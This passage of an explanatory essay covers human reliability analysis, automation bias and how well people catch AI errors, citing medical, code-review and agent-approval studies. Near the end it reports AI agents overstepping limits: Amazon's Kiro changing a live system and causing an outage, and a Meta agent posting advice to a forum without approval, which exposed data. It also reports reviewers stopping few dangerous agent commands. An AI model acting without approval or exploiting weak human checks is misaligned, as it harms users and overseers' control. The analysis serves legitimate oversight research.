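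The mistake did no harm, and one review praised the crew's teamwork. Dougherty thought ATHEANA had considerable merit but objected to the word "forcing". He reasoned that an action is an error only if the person could have succeeded, so it makes little sense to call a forced action an error. He pointed out that signs of a leak began to reach the Fort Calhoun crew after about 19 minutes, and that the emergency procedures gave operators several chances to turn the pumps back on. An analyst who considers only the moment of the mistake will miss these chances to correct it.

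The NRC has since developed the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, or IDHEAS, which brings much of this work together. Analysts consider how people could fail to detect information, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the decision, or coordinate with other teams. They also estimate separately the chance that people will do everything properly but run out of time. If Pc is the chance of failing in one of the five activities and Pt is the chance of running out of time, the human error probability is:

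HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

If the probability of a cognitive failure (Pc) is 0.05 and the probability of running out of time (Pt) is 0.1, the probability of human error is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145. Separating the two is useful at a terminal where the prediction covers only the next 200 seconds, because better training may do little for operators who understand the problem but cannot reach the button in time.

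### When two checks fail together

Safety barriers are seldom independent when the same people operate them. French and colleagues describe a system with seven barriers, each of which fails one time in ten. If the barriers were independent, all seven would fail together only once in 10 million times. But at Chernobyl in 1986, pressure to complete an engineering experiment within a fixed time put the operators under stress and led them to compromise several barriers at once.

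THERP has a way to allow for this. Let k be the probability that someone fails at a task when nothing has gone wrong before it, and let d be the degree of dependence on an earlier failure. The probability of failing after that earlier failure is:

d + (1 − d) × k

Swain and Guttmann defined five levels of dependence: zero (d = 0), low (d = 1/20), moderate (d = 1/7), high (d = 1/2) and complete (d = 1). Even low dependence between consecutive barriers raises the chance that all seven fail from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 1.1 million.

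The same arithmetic applies when a person and an AI system check for the same hazards. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, criticises a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers concluded that AI models were unsafe to use because none exceeded 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour argues that the models should be judged by how much safer they make a person's work. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards, an AI system misses 30%, and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The AI system is less accurate than the researcher but would still catch 70% of the hazards the researcher misses.

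Suppose, however, that the AI system reports first and the researcher reviews its report. THERP's equation gives the following results when k is 0.2.

| Dependence | Share of the AI's misses that the researcher also misses | Share of all hazards that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 6% |
| Low | 24% | 7.2% |
| Moderate | 31.4% | 9.4% |
| High | 60% | 18% |
| Complete | 100% | 30% |

A researcher working alone misses 20% of the hazards. Adding the AI system lowers this only to 18% at high dependence, and raises it at complete dependence. The miss rate is the same with or without the AI system when d is about 0.58. Above that value, the laboratory would be safer without the AI system, provided that the researcher still found 80% of the hazards alone.

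In another of Radpour's scenarios, a tired researcher on a night shift misses half of all hazards. If the AI system's checks are independent of the researcher's, the two together miss 15%. Even if the checks are completely dependent, they miss 30%, which is still much better than the researcher's 50% alone.

Radpour recognises that errors can be correlated, and says the most dangerous case is when people defer uncritically to wrong AI outputs. Automation bias is one cause of this. Radpour still expects the errors to be largely uncorrelated when the AI system only advises or audits, because a language model does not get tired or become used to bad practice. This is plausible, but the paper gives no measurements of how often people and models miss the same laboratory hazards. Both might miss a colourless gas in an unlabelled bottle, for the same reason.

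The 6% figure also depends on the researcher acting on every hazard the AI system reports. If the researcher dismisses a quarter of the correct warnings about hazards they would otherwise have missed, another 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 3.5% of hazards get through, for a total of 9.5%. Radpour describes false alarms as a nuisance and missed hazards as the potential catastrophe, but frequent false alarms make the researcher more likely to dismiss correct warnings.

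THERP's levels of dependence are uncertain. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the values of d had no documented technical basis. The 1983 handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the values from an experiment in which student operators started up a simulated nuclear plant. They used students because professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. Their method compares how often people fail at a second task after failing at the first with how often they would have failed at it anyway. In one pair of tasks, about 5 of 15 students failed at the first, and 1 of those 5 also failed at the second. With a base probability of 0.001, taken from SPAR-H, that gives a d of about 0.2.

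The paper's eight example pairs of tasks have values from about 0.2 to 1, all above THERP's "moderate" level. These figures are probably too high to use as typical values, because at least one student failed both tasks in every listed pair. When only five people fail the first task, one person failing both is enough to produce a value of 0.2. The results are preliminary, but they show that researchers can measure dependence by counting failures.

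A developer could do the same with people who review AI outputs. Suppose an AI system misses 300 of the 1,000 known hazards in a test, and the reviewers miss 120 of those 300, or 40%. If they miss 20% of hazards when working alone, d is (0.4 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25. Before attributing the higher miss rate to deference, the developer should ask other reviewers to look for the same 300 hazards without seeing the AI system's report. If they miss 35%, these hazards are harder to find than usual, and d falls to about 0.08. The remedies also differ, since hiding the report until reviewers have made their own check can prevent deference but won't make a hazard easier to see.

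Xiao and colleagues discuss a different way to combine AI with human reliability analysis, in which AI systems analyse data from sensors, wearable devices and control screens for signs that an operator is overloaded, tired or stressed. This could replace an analyst's general rating of "stress" with something closer to a live measurement. The method still assesses the operator's reliability, however, and an analyst cannot tell from the operator's heart rate whether the AI system's advice was good.

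### How many drivers could avoid the harm?

Car manufacturers use a coarser measure called controllability, which comes from ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate a hazardous event, such as a sudden loss of power steering, by judging how many drivers or other road users could avoid harm.

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general |
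| C1 | At least 99% could usually avoid harm |
| C2 | At least 90% could usually avoid harm |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% could usually avoid harm |

The engineers combine this class with ratings for how severe the injuries could be and how often the driving situation occurs. The result is a safety integrity level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D, or no special level for lesser risks. When both ratings are at their highest, an event in class C3 leads to level D, one in C2 to level C, and one in C1 to level B. The engineers therefore have to do less to prevent a fault if they expect more drivers to be able to avoid the harm.

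Controllability describes a population of drivers, whereas a human error probability describes opportunities to fail. A 10% failure rate might mean that every driver fails one time in ten, or that one driver in ten fails every time. The second case is worse for the drivers who always fail, who might be older or new drivers, and training everybody else would not help them.

The standard accepts a test with 20 drivers as a basic indication that an event belongs in C2. If all 20 succeed, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 85% of drivers would too, because 0.85²⁰ is about 0.04. Showing 90% with the same confidence would take 29 drivers with no failures, and showing 99% would take 299. The engineers also assume that the drivers are fit to drive, trained and obeying the law. This assumption is a reasonable starting point for a steering fault in an ordinary car, but it is much less reliable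 if the car has been steering itself for the past hour.

### Comparing predictions with real crews

Human reliability analysts have tested their predictions in nuclear power plant simulators. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) gives the overall results of the largest such test, which involved organisations from ten countries. Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through scenarios in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, using methods that included THERP, HEART, SPAR-H, CREAM and ATHEANA, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at specific actions. The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand, and the staff who analysed their performance did not see the predictions.

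Each crew faced a simple and a complex version of two accidents. In one accident, a tube ruptured in a steam generator. The complex version removed the radiation readings that would normally reveal the rupture, and 7 of the 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged generator as required. In the other accident, the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, and the crew had to start an emergency form of cooling called "bleed and feed". In the complex version, two of the three water-level indicators were wrong. Simulator problems left usable results from only 10 crews, and 7 of those did not start the emergency cooling before the generators ran dry.

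For the ruptured tube, the analysts' estimates for the same action could differ by a factor of up to about 100, even after NRC left out the highest and lowest estimate for each action. For the loss of water, the factor was about 10 or slightly more. No method consistently overestimated or underestimated the risk. Regulators sometimes choose a method because they believe it will overestimate the risk, but these results give little support for that belief.

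As a group, the analysts were better at ranking the actions by difficulty, although individual teams often got the order wrong. Many of them underestimated the chance of failure for the hardest actions. Some identified the conditions that would cause trouble but didn't account for them enough in their numbers. Others assumed that the hard thinking was over once the crew had chosen the right emergency procedure. In the simulator, crews kept interpreting the situation and making decisions while they followed the procedures, and different crews handled the same event in noticeably different ways.

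The experiment was too small to check low probabilities. When no crew fails in 10 attempts, the true probability of failure could easily be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. The researchers used a standard statistical adjustment, adding half a failure and one attempt to the counts, which gives 0.5/11, or about 0.05, with a range from 0.0002 to 0.17. For the emergency cooling, where 7 of 10 crews failed, the upper limit of the range was only about twice the lower one. The finding that analysts underestimated the chance of failure in the hardest actions is therefore more secure than any finding about the easy ones.

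The results also challenged the usual approach to dependence. All seven crews that started the emergency cooling too late to save the generators still started it before the reactor core was damaged. Most of the analysts had used THERP's model and predicted that the first failure would make a second considerably more likely. But the crews received new information as the accident developed, and they used it. NRC concluded that every method needed a significantly better treatment of dependence, one that paid more attention to how the situation changes and less to whether the same crew is working in the same room. An analyst who applies the THERP levels to someone reviewing AI outputs should ask what else that person will see before the harm occurs.

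Because almost every team in Norway used a different method, the researchers could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analysts. A second experiment, at a US plant's training simulator, had two teams for each of four methods and a ninth team that used a hybrid. This time the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the instructors. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment in full, and *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results.

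Only four crews took part. All four failed at the hardest action, which followed a loss of cooling water, and three failed at the next hardest. None failed at the other two actions the researchers measured. Most teams ranked the actions roughly correctly, though many again underestimated the hardest. For most actions, estimates from teams using the same method differed by no more than a factor of about 10. The two SPAR-H teams were less consistent than the pairs using the other methods.

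Much of the disagreement came from decisions that the methods left to the analysts. They had to decide how long a step would take, which performance-shaping factors applied and how strongly, and whether to give the crew credit for noticing and correcting its own mistakes. Some gave no credit because they preferred a cautious result. One team misunderstood what counted as failure. The analysts also disagreed widely about the easiest action. Liao and colleagues interpret this as a lack of agreement on how often people fail under good conditions.

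### What is the number good for?

Critics of human reliability analysis had expected such difficulties. In 1990, Dougherty complained that the established methods took too little account of how people think and the situations they face. Hollnagel called the established approach "decomposition" and argued that a person's performance is not the sum of many small actions that each have a fixed failure rate. What someone does at one step depends on what they are trying to achieve and what they have understood so far. Other critics said that nobody could express human behaviour as probabilities at all.

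French and colleagues raise a practical version of this objection. They argue that good managers understand people very well, but only a foolhardy one would claim to predict their behaviour correctly even 95% of the time. Yet designers often need overall failure rates below 1 in 10 million. French and colleagues conclude that the methods are too weak for the judgements regulators base on them, such as whether a plant meets a numerical safety target.

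They still think the analysis is worth doing, because it can help people improve a system while designing or running it. A rough ranking of likely failures shows designers where to look. Dougherty also thought that abandoning numbers would be premature, though he shared some of the critics' concerns. A written estimate also lets readers challenge its assumptions. If it says that the operator will catch 80% of the errors, independently of the AI system, a reader can ask for evidence of both claims, which is harder to do with a statement like "the operator will review the output".

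The simulator experiments support this more modest use, with some reservations. The analysts could often tell hard actions from easy ones, which is enough to set priorities. At the hydrogen terminal, 0.72 would be a poor basis for telling a regulator how many flammable clouds to expect, but the calculation behind it gives a good reason to examine the operator's screen. A developer can then test the new screen with real operators, which would give better evidence than another calculation with multipliers.

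Even with better numbers, analysts would still have to decide what counts as a failure. Dougherty argued that they need to consider deliberate departures from procedure as well as errors, and that neither necessarily leads to harm. His example was an emergency at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where the operators chose not to start bleed-and-feed cooling, although the procedure required it. Their decision turned out well, but the NRC shut the plant down for fourteen months afterwards. An analyst estimating the probability that a crew fails to start the cooling when required would have to count that decision as a failure.

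## Can a person checking an AI system catch its mistakes?

An organisation that counts human review as a safety barrier assumes that the reviewer will notice when an output is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined a similar assumption about industrial control rooms in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". Designers automated a process because they thought operators were unreliable, then kept an operator to watch the automation and take over when it failed. Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

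If a computer weighs more information than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its reasoning in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Operators at the hydrogen terminal, for example, cannot recalculate where escaping gas will be in 200 seconds, but they can check whether the prediction fits the gas detector readings. Bainbridge also expected operators to lose the skills they would need in an emergency.

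### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person's oversight is effective at reducing risk if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to change what the system does, or what happens as a result. A working stop button gives an operator causal power. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that make no difference, such as a broken button or a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections.

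An overseer has epistemic access when they know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and identify an action that would reduce it. An operator who sees that the gas detector readings contradict the model's prediction knows enough to pause the transfer, even without knowing why the prediction is wrong.

Self-control is the overseer's ability to choose any available action and carry it out. Lack of sleep or boredom can take it away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

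An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could override its output to make admissions less fair. Conflicting duties are a more ordinary problem. If the terminal's operator also has to get ships away on time, every pause makes that harder.

All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In practice they are likely to fail together. Exhaustion weakens both self-control and awareness of the situation, and a deadline of a few seconds can leave someone without time to understand the problem or act on it. Some remedies also have side effects. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers who have to justify their decisions may pay more attention, but they may let a doubtful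 output pass if they have to file a report after every override.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis from one overseer to a whole organisation. It divides oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops individual outputs. In systemic oversight, someone examines results over days or weeks and can have the model retrained or the work redesigned. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. For example, if the model misses more releases in an east wind, an operator watching one transfer at a time cannot tell, but an engineer comparing six months of predictions with the detector records could.

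Their framework also helps to identify where oversight failed. To monitor a system, people need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the intervention has to be feasible in the time available. Gaube and colleagues turned these requirements into a template and tried it on four uses of AI. In the hiring case, they found a risk that it would become unclear which of two official overseers was responsible, so having a second reviewer does not necessarily make it less serious when the first one misses a mistake.

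### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which requires counting the errors reviewers catch. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyze the search for bad outputs using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a faint signal from background noise. In this case, the signal is an error. Objecting to a wrong output is a hit, accepting it is a miss, and objecting to a correct output is a false alarm.

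Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Output is wrong | Output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | 80 hits | 495 false alarms |
| Reviewer accepts | 20 misses | 9,405 correct acceptances |

The reviewer objects 575 times, and 80 of those objections, or about 14%, are justified. Although the reviewer is capable and catches four errors in five, most of the objections are mistaken because correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones. If the developer improves the system until only 10 outputs in 10,000 are wrong, the same reviewer will catch 8 of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the objections will be justified.

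Langer and colleagues distinguish a reviewer's sensitivity from their response bias. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Its usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.84 + 1.64 ≈ 2.5

Response bias is a tendency to object too readily or too reluctantly. It depends on the reviewer's threshold, which is how much evidence they need before objecting. A reviewer with the same sensitivity could get any of these results by changing the threshold:

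| Reviewer's threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Justified objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 95 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| High | 56% | 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% |

This arithmetic helps to explain how rare errors and frequent false alarms can wear down attention. A reviewer who is tired of being wrong can raise the threshold from medium to high and avoid 396 false alarms. This lets through 24 more errors, but those may go unnoticed for months, whereas colleagues notice every needless delay. Overall accuracy is also a misleading measure of the reviewer's work. At the medium threshold, the reviewer makes the right decision on 9,485 outputs, or 95%, while someone who accepted everything without reading it would be right on 99%.

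Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that when a system is usually right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. People can develop "learned carelessness" if nothing bad happens for a while. Fatigue may instead make them worse at telling good outputs from bad. A manager can distinguish the two by looking at both hits (mistakes caught) and false alarms (good outputs wrongly flagged). If both have fallen, the reviewer has probably raised the threshold for objecting, and clearer instructions about when to object might help. If only hits have fallen, the reviewer is getting worse at telling good outputs from bad, and may need a break or better information.

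Langer and colleagues apply the same analysis to unfair outputs, but the organisation must first choose a standard of fairness. Two reviewers of a hiring system who disagree about what is fair will also disagree about which objections are hits. A reviewer looking at a single application may also be unable to see unfairness that consists of a lower acceptance rate for one group across thousands of applications.

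### When doctors receive wrong advice

In these terms, automation bias should appear as a lower hit rate among people who have seen the AI system's answer. Researchers have tested this most directly in medicine, where they can plant errors in the advice and compare the results.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

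Physicians whose ChatGPT recommendations had no planted errors averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the average also includes physicians who ignored the advice.

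Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice. Some of the 14-point difference may have arisen because good advice helped one group, rather than because bad advice harmed the other group's judgement. The trial still seriously challenges the idea that training is enough, which matters because Article 14 of the EU AI Act depends partly on overseers' awareness of automation bias.

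*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, avoided this problem by recording each expert's opinion before and after they saw the AI system's advice. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and decided whether it was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI system's side of the threshold. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, which is about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

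The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep using a real product with a 30% error rate.

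A trial of a lung pathology model seems to point the other way. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists were harmed by adopting a wrong prediction in only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 0.2%, and that improvements were more common than losses. But the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations. The rate of harm can be split into two parts:

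12/5,264 = (120/5,264) × (12/120) = 2.3% × 10%

The 2.3% describes the model, while the 10% covers what happened when it was wrong. The 0.2% can reasonably reassure a hospital deciding whether to use the model. An analyst who wants to count the pathologist as a barrier needs the 10%, because it is closer to the chance that the pathologist will miss a mistake the model has made. The 10% is still more encouraging than the mammography results, but it leaves out cases where pathologists followed a wrong prediction and would have been wrong without it.

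### Is the pair better than the AI system alone?

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Adding the AI system tended to help when the people were better than the system, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the system was better.

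Later medical trials fit this pattern fairly well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two further randomised trials. In one, GPT-4 helped physicians make better decisions about patient care, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the other, published in 2026, physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but again they were not clearly better than the AI alone.

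These results are evidence against expecting a reviewer to raise average accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about whether a reviewer reduces serious harm. Suppose the reviewer at the medium threshold corrects all 80 errors they catch, but also replaces all 495 correct outputs they object to with wrong ones. The final decisions then contain 515 errors, compared with 100 from the AI system alone, even though the reviewer has stopped 80% of the system's original errors.

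Whether the reviewer is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In this example, the reviewer does more good than harm if an uncorrected AI error is at least 6.2 times as harmful as a mistaken override (495/80 ≈ 6.2). At the hydrogen terminal, a mistaken override causes a short delay and a missed error can lead to a flammable cloud, so an operator who overrides too often may still be worth having. In a medical diagnosis, both kinds of mistake can injure the patient, so the case for the reviewer is weaker.

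### Reviewing code and approving commands

Software companies have adopted AI faster than hospitals, and their records show what happens to review when the workload rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44.

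The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on also fell, from 39% to 21%.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after adding them. In the two weeks after adding such a change, a developer was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to propose a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The automated reviews may have adequately replaced the human ones, or the human reviews may not have been preventing many reversals.

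A reversal means that somebody noticed a problem and chose to undo the change, so the reversal rate counts only errors that were caught late and undone. It leaves out bugs that developers repaired with another change, undetected errors such as security holes that nobody has found, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. The constant rate also hides growth in the number of reversals. If a company reverses 1% of its changes, it will reverse 10 out of 1,000 and 31 out of 3,100. He and his colleagues conclude that they cannot rule out costs to quality.

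Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had on all code in early 2024. The figure for other code was 46%, so reviewers seem to have less attention for all code, whether or not AI helped write it.

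Telling people that a developer used AI may not restore that attention. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied the author's job title and whether a label said the author had used AI. The job title affected the ratings, but the AI label did not.

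*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. The developers saved no time and felt no more confident. The reviews had redirected their attention, much as a wrong diagnosis can lead a physician to focus on the wrong symptoms.

Some developers now supervise AI agents that run commands on their computers. The AI company Anthropic originally designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto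 mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026 and announces that automated checks will replace most of these requests for many subscribers.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped checking. The reviewer in the worked example accepts 94% of outputs and still catches 80% of the errors. If nearly all commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. To find out how well people check, someone has to test them with commands known to be dangerous.

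Anthropic tested how often people reviewing an AI system's commands stop the dangerous ones, and the website Hyrax reports the results. People stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse over time. If people reviewed only the 116 commands that the classifier missed, and caught them at the same 13.6% rate, they would stop about 16 more.

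Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since business customers who use the automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests. A full comparison would also need both false-alarm rates, because a classifier could stop most dangerous commands by blocking many safe ones. But 13.6% is so low that an assessment of this kind of work should not treat a person's click on "approve" as a strong safeguard.

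The same users behave differently when they have a larger decision to make. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Many of those rejections may reflect a change of mind or a preference for another approach rather than a caught mistake, but they suggest that people are reading the plans. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a related change among experienced users, who approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. An assessor who counted only approved steps would mistake this change in supervision for a loss of oversight.

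### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, a US scholar who studies governments' use of algorithms, published an influential criticism of oversight rules in 2022 after analysing 41 policy documents. He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. They follow wrong outputs, override correct ones, and sometimes introduce their own biases. He also argued that the policies still make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial systems, because an official's signature seems to provide protection.

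Suppose a welfare office wants to use a model that wrongly accuses many people of fraud. The public might not accept automatic accusations, but might accept the model if a caseworker has to confirm each accusation. If the caseworkers confirm nearly everything, the rule lets the office use the model without protecting the people accused. The office and the model's supplier can also blame the caseworkers for mistakes. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge both dangers, and warn that oversight can create an illusion of control.

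Green proposed that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. Under his proposal, the public should then be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the system. He did not conclude that governments should remove people from decisions.

The main reply to Green is that organisations can design and test oversight. Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which operators did identify automated errors, and to several promising designs. One hides the system's output until reviewers have formed their own opinion. In another, a model produces a set of possible answers, with a known probability that the set contains the correct one. If the set contains a single answer, the system accepts it, and if there are several, a person chooses among them. This has produced more accurate decisions for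 certain tasks.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of another remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

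The improvement is encouraging, but the warning may be less effective in practice. The ratings came from three AI models of different families, which had a good chance of recognising the planted errors because they had not made them. If ChatGPT made a mistake on its own, the three models might share it, and the traffic light could be green when the physician most needed a warning.

Green's proposal and this reply both call for evidence that a particular form of oversight works. An organisation can collect it by planting known errors among real outputs and counting hits and false alarms. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100 planted errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that their true hit rate is between about 71% and 87%. The organisation should spread the errors over weeks of ordinary work, because someone who meets three errors in six cases has more reason to stay alert than someone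 who meets one in a hundred. It should also plant some at the end of long shifts, when Anthropic's figures suggest performance may be much worse.

The remaining disagreement is about what should happen before the test and after a bad result. Many organisations already use AI systems under untested human oversight, whereas Green would require them to show that the oversight works first. If the terminal's operators caught only 14 of 100 planted errors even with a better screen, writing their duty to check into the manual would not fix the problem. The company would have to stop using the model or justify running it as though almost nobody were checking it.

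## What does blaming an AI accident on human error explain?

A company that relies on people to check an AI system may also blame those people when something goes wrong. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), failed while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

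Nobody disputes that the outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, or that the engineer's role, meaning the set of permissions attached to an account, gave more access than expected. Most other details come from the Financial Times, which cited four unnamed people. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises the newspaper's account, in which the outage lasted 13 hours and engineers had let the agent work on a problem without intervening. Amazon calls the interruption brief and denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS.

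Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person typing the commands. Gizmodo accepts this but replies that, in this case, an AI agent made the error. Amazon has a good point about prevention, since narrower permissions would have blocked the change whoever proposed it. But a more cautious agent with the same permissions would also have prevented the outage. It is also unclear who the "user" was, because the engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up the role.

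Meta gave a similar explanation in March 2026, for an incident first reported by The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. Someone followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. According to Futurism, Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data.

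A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had done nothing except answer a question, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". But the agent also acted when it posted the answer to a forum without approval. The Verge's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), indicates that the answer was meant only for the employee who requested it. The spokesperson added that a footer identified the writer as a bot, which gives readers a reason to be careful in general but does not show them which answers are wrong.

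Both explanations leave out decisions that the companies had made earlier.

| Decision | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could do | Act with its operator's permissions, although Kiro normally needs two approvals | Post on an internal forum without its user's approval |
| What one engineer could do | Let the agent change a live system | Take a step that exposed sensitive data |
| What the company told staff | To use Kiro instead of outside tools | That a bot had written the answer |
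| How soon the problem ended | After a reported 13 hours | After almost two hours |

Each decision may have had a good reason, but a different choice in almost any row could have prevented or shortened the incident. Meta is probably right that a check would have avoided the problem, but it singles out one of several such choices.

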